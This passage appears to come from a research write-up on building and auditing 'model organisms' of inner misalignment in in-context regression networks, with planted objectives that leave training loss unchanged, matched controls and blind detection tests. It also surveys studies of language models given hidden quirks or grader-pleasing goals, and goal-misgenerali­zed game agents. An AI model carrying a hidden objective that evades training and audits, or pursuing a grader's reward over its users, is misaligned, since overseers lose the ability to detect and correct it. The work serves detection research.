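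A builder who wants a wrong penalty to remain visible on long prompts could make it grow with the context length $n$, since the effect of a fixed wrong penalty fades as $n$ increases. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a ridge layer with a total penalty of $n\lambda$, to keep the solution stable when the learned features nearly repeat one another. In the standard regression setup, the best penalty does not grow with $n$. When the inputs cover all directions equally, the $n\lambda$ penalty multiplies the least-squares estimate by $1/(1+\lambda)$ at every context length. For $\lambda = 0.25$ and task weights of variance 1, the error per coordinate therefore never falls below 0.04.

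### An explicit inner loop

In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), the builder writes the inner optimization into the program, including the inner loss and the direction of the step. For each training task, an inner loop takes one or more gradient steps from shared starting parameters, using a few of the task's examples. An outer loop then adjusts the starting parameters to reduce the error on further examples from the same task. In linear regression, the formula for $v_1$ above gives one inner step, and the outer loop learns $v_0$.

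In *Meta-Learning with Negative Learning Rates*, Bernacchia (2021) derived the final error for linear regression with one inner step. He found that when there are more parameters than outer-loop examples, the best inner learning rate during training is always negative, so the inner loop should increase the error on the examples it sees.

The analysis assumes that the outer loop trains to convergence. The final test uses a new task and a separate learning rate. In $d$ dimensions, with $n$ inner examples per task, the training rate $\alpha$ affects the final error through the ratio

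$$R(\alpha) = \frac{1 + \alpha^2 d/n}{(1-\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2 (d+1)/n},$$

which multiplies the part of the error caused by label noise in the outer loop's examples. One of Bernacchia's experiments had 60 dimensions and three tasks, each with 30 inner and two outer examples. For these values, $R$ is 1 without an inner step, 0.50 at the best rate of −1.01 and 1.98 at the worst rate of 0.49. The measured errors were slightly higher than the theory predicted, but the curve had the same shape.

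The two parts of the ratio suggest an explanation. The numerator is the noise that reaches the outer loop, and the denominator measures how strongly the starting vector affects predictions after the inner step. A downhill step partly replaces the starting vector with information from the current task, which makes the starting vector harder to estimate. An uphill step increases its influence, so the outer loop can estimate the tasks' average weights more accurately from the same noisy labels.

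This is a real case in which an inner step that opposes its own loss helps the outer goal. It is much weaker evidence that training produces networks that pursue the wrong objective:

- **The researcher chose the rate.** The outer loop learned only the starting vector. With more parameters than outer examples, it can fit those examples perfectly at almost any rate, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer a negative one. The advantage appears only in the test error.
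- **The finished model still descends.** Bernacchia shows that the best rate on the new task is always positive. With 20 examples in 60 dimensions, a step at rate 0.2 multiplies the error due to the starting vector by 0.76, while a step at −0.2 multiplies it by 1.56.
- **The effect needs few tasks.** As the number of tasks grows without limit, the training rate stops mattering. In-context regression usually draws a new task for every prompt, so this advantage of ascent would be negligible.

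Bernacchia also trained a neural network with two layers of 400 units on a quadratic function, and the best inner learning rate during training was again negative, at −0.0075. Bernacchia leaves open whether the result holds for nonlinear models without surplus parameters. To build a model that increases its inner loss when deployed, one would have to keep the negative rate at test time, where it makes predictions worse.

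### What further training does to a planted objective

If $\lambda$ is trainable, the builder sets only its starting value. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (2018), which puts a ridge layer on top of an image-processing network, notes that the outer loop can learn $\lambda$ along with the features. In *Meta-LSQ* (2026), a method with a closed-form solver and no learned feature network, the learned penalty changes with the noise level in the direction the $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ formula predicts.

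Freezing $\lambda$ is not enough if the features remain trainable, since multiplying every input by $c$ divides the effective penalty by $c^2$, as noted earlier:

$$c\,x_\star \cdot \bigl(c^2 X^\top X + \lambda I\bigr)^{-1} c\,X^\top y = x_\star \cdot \Bigl(X^\top X + \frac{\lambda}{c^2} I\Bigr)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

A planted penalty of 1 becomes the correct 0.04 when $c = 5$, but most of the gain comes at a much smaller $c$. In the earlier example with three examples' worth of coverage, doubling the features ($c = 2$) lowers the error per coordinate from 0.070 to 0.017, which is 93% of the possible improvement. Training therefore strongly favors starting to cancel the penalty.

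Training can change the penalty further by stretching individual directions. If the features are $Ax$ for an invertible matrix $A$, a penalty on the squared length of the feature weights becomes $\lambda\, w^\top (A^\top A)^{-1} w$ in terms of the original weights $w$. Training can produce almost any quadratic penalty this way, but the penalty stays centred at zero because the ridge layer returns zero whenever all the labels are zero.

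A builder can block the overall rescaling by making the penalty proportional to the average squared length of the features, so that $c$ cancels. The model could still change the relative scale of different feature directions. Applying the ridge layer to the raw inputs prevents this too, but removes most of the transformer.

An inner gradient loop has the same weakness. *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?* (Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) extended Bernacchia's analysis to inputs of any scale. In its formula, the inner learning rate is always multiplied by the squared scale of the inputs, so rescaling features by $c$ changes a planted rate of $\alpha$ to $c^2\alpha$. Since $c^2$ cannot be negative, rescaling can weaken a planted ascent step but not reverse it. A hand-set attention layer offers less protection, because training can reverse the sign of its projection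 or its read-out.

The right training data can also remove the other planted changes. For one gradient step from a trainable starting vector $v_0$, Zhang, Wu and Bartlett proved that training with infinitesimal steps moves $v_0$ to the true average of the tasks if the inputs vary in every direction. Li and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that the best example weights for one step are unique apart from their overall scale. In the standard setup, the order of the examples carries no information, so the best weights must all be equal wherever this result applies. A planted preference for recent examples would then raise the training loss, and training could remove it by opening the gates.

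### A planted preference that costs no training loss

The following example is an illustration, not a reported experiment. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, but every training input, in the context and the query, has the form $(x_1, 0)$. The second coordinate has no effect on the labels. The builder plants the inner objective

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - v \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert v - (0, a) \rVert^2 ,$$

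with $\lambda$ at its correct value for the training noise. Writing $x_{i1}$ for the first coordinate of example $i$, the minimizer is

$$v = \left(\frac{\sum_i x_{i1}\,y_i}{\sum_i x_{i1}^2 + \lambda},\; a\right).$$

The first weight is the usual ridge estimate. The second is always $a$, because the context contains no information about it. During training, the second weight multiplies zero, so $a$ doesn't affect the predictions, and the network can reach the lowest possible training loss with any value of $a$, such as $0$ or $3$.

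The planted term adds $a x_2$ to the prediction, where $x_2$ is the test query's second coordinate. With $a = 3$, the prediction for the query $(1, 0.5)$ is 1.5 too high. The error is linear in $x_2$ with slope $a$, which a tester could check by varying only $x_2$.

The mismatch is most visible when the context stays on the first axis. If the context also covers the second axis with strength $s$, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated in the context, the planted preference shrinks from $a$ to $a\lambda/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.04$ and $s = 1$, less than 4% of it remains. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ would leave half, and that penalty would be correct if the noise and the task weights had equal variance.

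Further training on the same data would not remove the preference, because the gradient with respect to $a$ is zero at every step. In the corresponding one-step model, which the theorem of Zhang, Wu and Bartlett covers, training corrects the starting vector only in directions where the inputs vary and leaves its other components at their initial values.

Weight decay would shrink $a$ if it applied to the parameter that stores $a$. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step multiplies $a$ by 0.99999. No gradient opposes the shrinkage, so after 500,000 steps less than 1% of $a$ remains. With a coefficient of 0.01, about 61% would remain. Weight decay helps here only because the right answer is zero. If the true second weight were always 5, weight decay would still pull the network towards zero.

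A little varied data also corrects the preference, and for a better reason, because the training loss then penalizes $a$. Suppose 1% of training queries have a second coordinate with variance 1, while contexts stay on the first axis. The expected loss rises by $0.01a^2$, or 0.09 for $a = 3$. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 would leave about 14% of $a$ after 10,000 steps and almost none after 50,000. To keep the mismatch, the builder has to exclude such queries completely or freeze $a$.

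### What a planted objective is evidence for

If a method finds no preference for $(0, a)$ in a network built to have one, the method has failed, whereas the same result in an ordinary trained network could mean that no such preference exists. Hand-set linear layers give the most certain answers because their formulas hold for all prompts. In a hybrid with trained features, the builder knows the formula in terms of the features but still has to measure the penalty it implies for the original inputs.

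This certainty comes without evidence about how the flaw arises. Inserting ascent by reversing a sign shows that a network can perform ascent, and that a particular method can or cannot detect it. It doesn't show how often training would find such weights from a random start, so it is only an existence proof, in the terms of the 2023 proposal on model organisms.

Researchers can recover some of that evidence by planting an objective, training every part of the network, and checking which flaws survive. Training on varied data should correct a wrong penalty, a displaced starting vector or unequal example weights, but a preference in a direction the data don't use should survive unless weight decay removes it. Because the builder supplied the flaw, its survival is still weaker evidence than its spontaneous appearance would be.

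The unused direction comes closest to closing that gap. Ordinary random initialization also gives the starting vector some component in that direction, and training without weight decay leaves it unchanged. If the initial values have a standard deviation of 0.02, this unplanted preference would typically cause an error of about 0.02 on a query with $x_2 = 1$. The builder's choice of $a = 3$ makes this kind of error 150 times as large.

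## Checking the finished model against controls

A detection method that flags a planted preference may be reacting to some other feature of the network. In the two-coordinate example, the planted value $a = 3$ was 150 times the size of a typical initial value, so an auditor who sorted the network's parameters by size would probably find it near the top without learning anything about objectives. To rule out such shortcuts, the builder needs a control, a second network that differs from the model organism only in its inner objective.

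### A matched control

The control should have the same architecture, training data, number of training steps and final training loss. If the losses differ, a method can separate the two networks by accuracy alone. The planted preference allows an exact match, because the second coordinate is zero in every training prompt, so two networks that differ only in $a$ give identical predictions there. A control with $a = 0$ tests for false alarms. A control with $a = -3$ also makes the sorting shortcut fail, because it contains a number of equal magnitude.

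Other mismatches are harder to pair with a control that performs equally well in training. A network that follows dMMSE is more accurate on its training tasks than one that follows ridge regression, and a late checkpoint has lower training loss than an early one from the same run.

Limiting the range of tasks can give a closer match. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on linear tasks whose weight vectors covered a limited range of directions, with 180° covering all of them. Networks trained on ranges below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the range but failed outside it, while those trained on wider ranges learned a general solution. A builder could compare the accuracy of a narrow-range network and a full-range one on tasks inside the narrow range. With little noise and more examples than dimensions, the examples almost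 determine the answer, so the two networks' errors should be nearly equal.

Two models can have the same average error but make different predictions, so the builder should also measure the squared difference between the organism's and the control's predictions on training prompts. This difference should be no larger than the one between two controls with different random seeds.

### Seeds and advance predictions

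One successful run does not show that a recipe reliably produces an objective. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them correctly, or did neither. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. On strings with equal numbers but wrong nesting, some networks classified by the counts and others by the nesting, depending on depth, weight decay and seed. A third group classified by the first symbol alone. That rule misclassifies half of the negative training examples, so these networks must have used it only on unfamiliar strings.

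Averaging over seeds can hide such splits. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes addition experiments in which runs formed a successful group and a failing group, with the mean accuracy in between. If half the seeds followed ridge regression with $\lambda = 0.04$ and half with $\lambda = 1$, the average $\lambda$ of 0.52 would describe none of them. The builder should therefore report the result for every seed.

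If 20% of runs learn a different formula, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of five seeds will produce it. With 15 seeds, the number Li and colleagues used for each setting, that chance falls to 3.5%.

Before testing the model, the builder should write down what each candidate formula predicts on the distinguishing inputs and how large an error is acceptable. Otherwise the builder can too easily pick a formula afterwards that happens to fit.

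### The same behaviour from different recipes

Studies of language models suggest that training with several seeds of one recipe is not enough either. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 model organisms from two small language models, using seven training recipes. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk and base model showed the quirk about equally often, in most cases to within six percentage points of a reference organism. They then tried to recover the quirks with four methods that examine activations.

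Success still varied widely between recipes, and the ranking of recipes often changed with the quirk, the method and the base model. Distillation, which here meant training a fresh model on text written by an organism, had a particularly large effect. One method, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was 41.1% accurate on directly trained organisms and 16.3% accurate on distilled ones. Mixing in unrelated training data, which should make a quirk harder to find, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

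Changing the order of the training data had little effect, but the researchers tested this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to detect. On this evidence, the seven recipes matter more than the repetitions, and a detection method that works on one recipe may fail on another that produces the same behaviour.

For a regressor, the builder could write the preference into a ridge layer, put it in the starting vector of a gradient step, or distil it into an ordinary transformer. With distillation, the teacher's outputs on training prompts do not depend on $a$, so a student with its own random starting weights could not learn the preference from them. It would also need prompts with a nonzero second coordinate, which would become part of its training range. The mismatch would then be only with the builder's intention, as with any computed target.

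### Criteria that need a base model

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose three criteria for a model organism: it should reliably show the target behaviour, keep its general capabilities, and produce natural outputs, including its written reasoning and activations. They judge each organism against the base model it came from.

Detection worked better on models that scored higher on these criteria, meaning that training had damaged them less. Wang and colleagues retested 19 of the organisms from Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they would most directly produce. Success at reading the quirk this way correlated with general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and the naturalness of the reasoning (0.58).

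The relationship was less consistent in their own organisms, which had biases about patients' gender, age or race in medical questions. Among the gender-bias organisms, better chat quality correlated with fewer bias-related words in a similar readout (−0.40). Among the race-bias organisms, higher medical accuracy correlated with more such words (+0.49). Damage to an organism may therefore make a detection method look either worse or better than it is, though Wang and colleagues note that such correlations do not establish a cause.

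A single capability score can also miss damage. *your model organisms might be fried*, a research note from a team at Arcadia Alignment, finds that many model organisms keep their scores on a standard knowledge test but become much worse at following instructions and much less consistent in their preferences. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioned fictional names from the training data. One commenter objected that organisms built to have an unusual character need not behave like normal assistants, so the importance of such damage depends on the purpose. The damage matters a great deal when testing detection methods, because an auditor may detect it instead of the objective.

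A regressor trained from scratch has no base model, but the matched control can take over most of its role:

| Criterion | Measure for a language model | Measure for a regressor |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | How often it appears on triggering prompts | Distance from the planted formula on distinguishing inputs |
| No such behaviour elsewhere | How often it appears without the trigger | Distance from the control on training prompts |
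| General capability | Knowledge and chat scores relative to the base model | Error relative to the control, including on changed prompts where both formulas agree |
| Natural reasoning | Whether a judge can tell it from the base model's | None, since the output is a single number |
| Natural activations | Whether differences from the base model reveal the training goal | Whether summary statistics identify organisms among unseen seeds |

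The target-behaviour criterion still applies and becomes more exact. Activations need the most care, because the same unit can have different roles in networks trained from different seeds. A classifier given raw activations could therefore separate any two networks, whatever their objectives. The builder can instead compute statistics such as the largest parameter in each layer or the typical length of the activation vectors. If a classifier trained on these statistics recognizes model organisms trained from new seeds, the construction has left a trace that an auditor could use to detect them without finding the objective.

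Another option is to train the control first and then fine-tune a copy of it into the organism, so that the control serves as the base model. This allows all the comparisons that need a base model, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which narrow fine-tuning left readable traces in the activation differences. Szablewski and colleagues found that their strongest results generally required a reference model, which auditors of real systems often lack. In a realistic test, the auditor should therefore not know which network is the control.

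### Checking that the target is really there

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, offer a useful standard for validating model organisms. They study whether a language model does what it believes its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. To test their method, they fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please an automated grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Each copy received about 33.7 million training tokens, so the amount of training could not explain differences between them.

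They checked the targets in two ways before applying the method:

| Organism | Names its target when asked | Acts for its target |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 99% | 67% |
| User | 82% | 72% |
| Leadership | 94% | 70% |

The right-hand column comes from 54 new tasks per organism in which the three parties wanted different things. These tasks came from the same kind of environment as the training data. With so few tasks, each rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points.

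The method trains two copies of a model on documents that give the grader and another party opposite preferences, with the preferences swapped between the copies, and measures how much the behaviour changes. Averaged over three features of coding style, it recovered the targets of the grader and leadership organisms in all four coding evaluations. For the user organism, the results pointed slightly towards the grader in three of the four. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to a weak organism, since the original model already favoured the grader and training did shift the results towards users. That is plausible, but the user organism had the highest rate of acting for its target, and only its answers to direct questions hinted at a problem.

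A regressor outputs only numbers, so the builder can't question it about its objective and can only check its behaviour. But the builder can run that check on thousands of prompts and compare the results with an exact formula. Testing under opposite conditions also works here. A preference of $a = 3$ raises the prediction by 1.5 at the query (1, 0.5) and lowers it by 1.5 at (1, −0.5). The first coordinate contributes equally to both predictions, so subtracting the second prediction from the first leaves exactly 3 and cancels any error they share.

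### A blind test

Once the organisms pass these checks, an auditor who does not know their objectives can try to identify them. Suppose inputs have three coordinates, and training uses only the first. The builder makes 12 regressors and randomly gives each one of four objectives: a preference of 3, 0 or −3 on the second coordinate, or a preference of 3 on the third. The auditor knows about the three options for the second coordinate and may also answer "none of these". An auditor who guesses at random would get three right on average, and would get seven or more right only 1.4% of the time.

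On training-range prompts, the score should stay near three, because all 12 networks follow the same formula. A score of seven or more suggests that the networks are not properly matched, and the builder should find the cause before going on. To check whether the auditor is competent, the builder can add a few networks with an obviously wrong ridge penalty and score them separately. The auditor should identify these networks at this stage, because their objective is visible on ordinary prompts.

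**Shifted prompts.** The score should now rise to 12 if the auditor can choose the queries freely. An auditor who varies only the second coordinate will mistake a preference on the third for no preference at all, and will get about nine right. The builder can also predict how hard it is to tell two formulas apart. If their predictions differ by $\Delta$ on each of $k$ prompts, and the network's outputs scatter independently around the true formula with standard deviation $s$, choosing the closer formula is right with probability

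$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\Delta}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.05$ and a second coordinate of only 0.01, preferences of 0 and 3 differ by 0.03. One query gives the right answer 62% of the time, ten queries 83%, and 100 queries 99.9%. At a second coordinate of 0.5, one query is enough. Real errors are often correlated between prompts, so the builder should check these figures on networks whose objectives are known.

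**Weights.** An auditor who has already scored 12 using shifted prompts cannot improve on that with access to the weights. A different auditor should therefore receive the weights right after the training-range prompts and commit to an answer without running the networks on shifted inputs. A score of 12 is possible for a ridge layer with a readable preference. Nobody knows what score to expect for a distilled transformer, but a score of seven would be evidence that the method extracts some information from the weights.

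Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this can work. Attention patterns on strings within the training range helped predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings. However, some of the attention heads whose patterns predicted the nesting rule suppressed it, so a correct answer does not prove that the auditor has found the mechanism.

Results from language models suggest that the gains will be modest. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to follow hidden decision rules. An auditing system saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted further decisions. When the models had no training in explaining themselves, the ten decisions alone gave 75% accuracy. Tools based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, added three to five percentage points.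 The other tools for examining the model's internals made little difference. Without the ten-decision baseline, 75% accuracy with any of these tools could have been mistaken for evidence that the tool worked.

The builder should grade the auditor on whether it identifies the planted objective, not on how convincing its proposed mechanism seems. Mechanisms are commonly scored by keeping one part of the network, called a circuit, replacing the signals from the rest, and measuring how well the output is preserved. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size that four automated methods had found in language models. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well got the better score. Their measure of answer quality also relied on replaced signals, so it is imperfect too. A builder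 who has planted a known formula can avoid this problem by checking the auditor's answer against it.

### Signs of a failed build

If the control also diverges from its formula on the shifted prompts, the organism's errors there are not evidence of a planted objective. *SSA* (2025) reports this kind of general failure in networks trained on linear functions. Errors rose sharply as the coefficients of the test functions grew, in every architecture tested, including transformers without the usual hidden layers. A builder who sees this should reduce the shift until the control follows its formula again.

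If networks trained from different seeds follow different formulas, the recipe does not determine the inner objective. The builder can still use individual networks and label each one with the formula it follows, but should report how many runs failed. Keeping only the clearest cases would make detection look easier than it is.

If a network fits none of the reference estimators, there is no known answer to grade an auditor against. A short list of estimators can be enough in a related problem. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) shows that when networks predict the next symbol of a sequence, their predictions almost always approximate one of four known predictors, across different numbers of training tasks and stages of training. If a regressor stays far from every candidate, the builder can train it for longer or look for a missing formula, but should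 leave it out of the blind test until it fits a candidate.

A repaired model needs the full set of checks again. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, reports that a data bug taught some of its models to invent messages from the user. Three models retrained on corrected data showed no invented messages when examined, and they kept an average of 95.4% of the base model's performance on four instruction-following tests. Retraining a regressor to remove an unwanted error could also change the planted formula, so the old measurements would no longer apply.

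## Whether such a model is an example of inner misalignment

A regressor that passes these checks follows a known formula, but not the one its builder wanted, and the two give different answers. Calling this inner misalignment is a stronger claim that requires four conditions: the network must optimize something when it runs, its objective must be identifiable, that objective must differ from the outer one, and the network must stay competent while following it.

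### The four conditions

Hubinger and colleagues count training as an optimizer because it performs a search, and a network that takes repeated gradient steps on a candidate vector performs a small version of that search. Deep trained regressors may also optimize iteratively. Their predictions improve from layer to layer like those of Newton's method, and *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* shows that one layer can compute one Newton iteration, given a few extra layers before and after. However, similar predictions cannot confirm that the trained networks use iterative optimization.

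A network with a built-in ridge solver certainly optimizes. Hubinger and colleagues mention a similar system, a planning network whose designers built gradient descent into it, but they reserve the term mesa-optimizer for an optimizer that training produces. The first condition, that the model optimizes, is therefore most certain in designs where training did not produce the optimizer.

Regressors meet the second condition best, because an experimenter can compare their outputs with exact formulas. Whether they meet the third depends on what "outer objective" covers. If it means the average loss on training prompts, a network that follows dMMSE after training on a few tasks has no mismatch with it. But in the maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, the base objective rewards reaching any door, even though every training door is red, so it applies beyond the training data. Squared error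 on the query label also applies to new tasks, and the dMMSE network does badly on them by that measure.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) offers a provisional test of competence. A model is capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well quickly, compared with training a model from scratch. Under the paper's definition, a model that misgeneralizes its goal must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. A builder could test a dMMSE network by training it further on fresh tasks and counting the steps it needs to reach ridge regression. Some of these networks came close to ridge regression earlier in training, but they may have since lost the ability.

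| Source of the mismatch | Optimizes when it runs | Objective | Differs from the intended answers on | Competent there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New noise level in tests | Probably, if deep | Ridge regression with the training $\lambda$ | Prompts with new noise | Yes, if $\lambda$ stays fixed |
| Few training tasks | Unclear | dMMSE | New tasks | Needs the tuning test |
| Inputs far outside the training range | Unclear | Often none | Shifted prompts | Often not |
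| Single linear attention layer | One step at most | Exact formula | Prompts with other input covariances | Follows its formula, but cannot fit varied inputs |
| Ridge solver with a planted preference | Yes, by design | Exact formula | Queries in the unused direction | Yes |

The planted preference comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but only because the builder supplied both the optimizer and the flaw. The single linear layer meets them less well, but its flaw comes from training alone, which builds the input covariance of the training prompts into its objective. Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure in this direction. They argue that training can favour proxies over the base objective because computing in advance what usually holds in the training data can save a model work.

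### Whether a network with a fixed objective is an optimizer

The best-known objection to the first condition comes from an online discussion of von Oswald and colleagues' finding that a linear attention layer can take a gradient step on squared error. The forum post *Paper*, which summarizes the study, quotes the commenter davidad, who took the finding as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are "real in practice". Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that the label "mesa-optimizer" is vacuous for a system that cannot adapt to a change of objective, because any program maximizes some function, such as one that is highest when the program does exactly what it does.

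The objection rests on the difference between a program that can differentiate any function it receives and one that computes a single fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of something. For example, a program that doubles its input returns the derivative of $x^2$, but it cannot differentiate $x^3$. The attention layer is the second kind of program, because its weights contain the gradient step for squared error and no input can make it reduce absolute error instead.

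Someone could build a different layer for a different objective, but its objective would be fixed too. *Transformers with Signatures* (2026) constructs a transformer for the lasso, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights to the squared error. In each layer, attention approximates a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error. A hidden layer then applies

$$S_{\eta\lambda}(u) = \operatorname{sign}(u)\,\max(|u| - \eta\lambda,\; 0)$$

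to every coordinate of the estimate, which moves it towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and stops it there. (The hidden layer also keeps the coordinates within a fixed range.) Setting $\eta\lambda$ to zero would turn the lasso into least squares without any change to the attention weights. The objective is fixed, but a builder can replace one part of it and reuse the rest.

One person who replied to nostalgebraist accepted that an optimizer should be a search process that someone can retarget, and asked how much retargeting is enough. They imagined one transformer that switches between minimizing absolute, squared and largest error on a cue in the prompt, and another that switches when someone changes a parameter inside the network. There may be no sharp line between retargeting a circuit and replacing it with another.

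The cue version is easy to set up in regression. Let the context contain three examples with input 1 and labels 0, 0 and 3. The best weight is 0 for absolute error, 1 for squared error and 1.5 for the largest error. A network that gives all three answers on cue has some flexibility, although it could simply contain three separate procedures. For a harder test, the cue could specify an exponent $p$, with the network minimizing the sum of the errors raised to that power. For this context and any $p > 1$, the best weight is

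$$\frac{3}{1 + 2^{1/(p-1)}},$$

which is 1.33 at $p = 4$. If $p = 4$ never occurred in training, a correct answer would be evidence of a more general procedure.

Existing networks pass only weaker tests. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) studies transformers that select among algorithms according to the data in the prompt. They are trained with squared error on regression data and logistic loss on classification data. But both losses are lowest when the network predicts the average label, so a single posterior mean that covers both kinds of task could explain the switch between algorithms.

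*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer example of switching objectives on cue. It trains small networks to output the best action in a perceptual task, with the parameters of the cost function among the inputs, including one that sets how much worse it is to overshoot a target than to undershoot it. Changing this parameter while keeping the measurement fixed changes the objective that the output minimizes. Yet a network with four small hidden layers may have learned a smooth function from inputs to actions without running any search. Switching on cue is therefore not enough to show that a network is optimizing, and evidence from inside the network is still needed.

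The objection holds for a layer that takes one fixed step. It is weaker for a ridge solver, which minimizes a new objective as soon as someone changes its penalty or the vector it shrinks towards. Whether it holds for deep trained networks is an open question. A builder can also avoid the objection by claiming only goal misgeneralization, since the definition that Shah and colleagues use does not require an internal representation of a goal.

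### Objectives about the world

Another participant in the discussion agreed that the networks run an optimization process but doubted that this mattered for safety. Arguments that AI systems will seek power depend on an objective that scores real-world consequences, whereas a regressor's objective scores a vector against the numbers in a prompt. The reply was that an optimizer's objective need not score real-world consequences. Gradient descent on a network's weights has no such objective, and people still call it an optimizer.

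This settles how to use the word, but the safety point still holds. During training, the context contains the true labels regardless of what the network predicted, so a bad prediction cannot make the next input worse. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated more and more negative reward, whereas standing still would have scored about zero.

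A regressor can reproduce part of this. In the earlier case, training used only the weights −1 and +1, and the true weight is 0.1. After eight examples, dMMSE predicts 1.0 at input 1, with a squared error of 0.81. Always predicting zero would give an error of 0.01. Following the wrong formula precisely is much worse here than ignoring the data, but the harm does not extend beyond the prompt.

### A false belief or a wrong goal

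Most of the mismatched networks in the earlier sections still fit their contexts by squared error and differ only in what they assume about the noise or the tasks. They could naturally be described as having the right goal and a false belief. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this, noting that training can build information about the base objective into a prior on tasks, where it has "no direct bearing on the mesa-objective".

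Behaviour often fits both descriptions. Straub and colleagues point out that a person who throws short of a target may believe that targets tend to be close, or may be avoiding overshoots. In 100 simulated datasets, they estimated the prior and the cost less accurately when both were unknown than when they fixed one at its true value. In real data from a person producing a set force, the inferred prior depended greatly on the assumed cost function. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* even treats cost functions as a form of prior, citing the complete class theorem.

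Varying the uncertainty helps to separate the prior from the cost, because the prior has less influence when the evidence is stronger, while the cost applies to whatever belief results. In earlier work on perception, Straub and colleagues recovered both the prior and the cost of effort well from 45 simulated trials at each of two levels of perceptual noise. Ninety trials at a single level gave less certain estimates.

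In regression, varying the number of examples helps distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. A wrong ridge penalty behaves like a mistaken belief, because its shrinkage fades as examples accumulate. A penalty on large outputs behaves like a different goal, since the shrinkage it causes stays constant however many examples there are.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests another way to tell failures of competence from pursuit of a wrong goal, for agents that plan with a model of their environment. A better model should reduce failures of competence. But if the agent's estimate of reward is biased, a better model could help the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The hand-set ascent layers resemble the second case, since each extra layer moves the estimated weights further from the true ones. But they also fail on the training prompts,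 so further training would tend to remove them.

Neither test is decisive for dMMSE. Its error on a new task does not shrink with more examples, which looks like a wrong goal. But the cause is a belief that gives the true task a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise.

The planted preference for the weight vector $(0, a)$ is also closer to a belief than it first appears, because examples that cover the second coordinate override it. A builder gets nearer to a goal by scoring the prediction itself. As an illustration, suppose a ridge layer that shrinks towards zero gives the prediction $r$, and a fixed final step outputs the number $q$ that minimizes

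$$(q - r)^2 - 2b\,x_2\,q .$$

The minimizer is $q = r + b x_2$. Every training prompt has $x_2 = 0$, so the extra term adds no training loss. With $b = 3$, the prediction at the query (1, 0.5) is 1.5 too high, the same error as with a planted weight of $a = 3$. When context examples that cover the second coordinate with strength 1 are added, with a true second weight of zero, no noise and $\lambda = 0.04$, the error from the planted weight falls to 0.06, but the error from the output preference is still 1.5. The output preference resembles a goal more than the other constructions do, because information about the task does not change it.

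A determined critic could still call it a belief that query labels exceed what the context implies by $3x_2$. The experimenter can exclude this reading only by assuming that the same rule produces both the context labels and the query label.

Psychologists face the same ambiguity with people. In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used different pairs of priors and costs that have the same best responses, and tested whether people reacted when one pair replaced another. Someone who learned the responses by trial and error has no reason to react, whereas someone with separate internal models of prior and cost may. The results supported separate models in an interval-timing task but not in a visuomotor rotation task.

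If a builder switched pairs in this way while training a regressor, a network already at the optimum would also have the lowest possible loss under the new pair, so the average gradient would be zero and the network would not change. Ordinary training therefore gives no reason to expect a regressor to store its belief and its goal separately. The construction with an output preference stores them separately because the builder put them in different layers.

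### Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning

The closest experimental comparison to these regressors is with game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this kind of result to explain goal misgeneralization, which it describes as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data.

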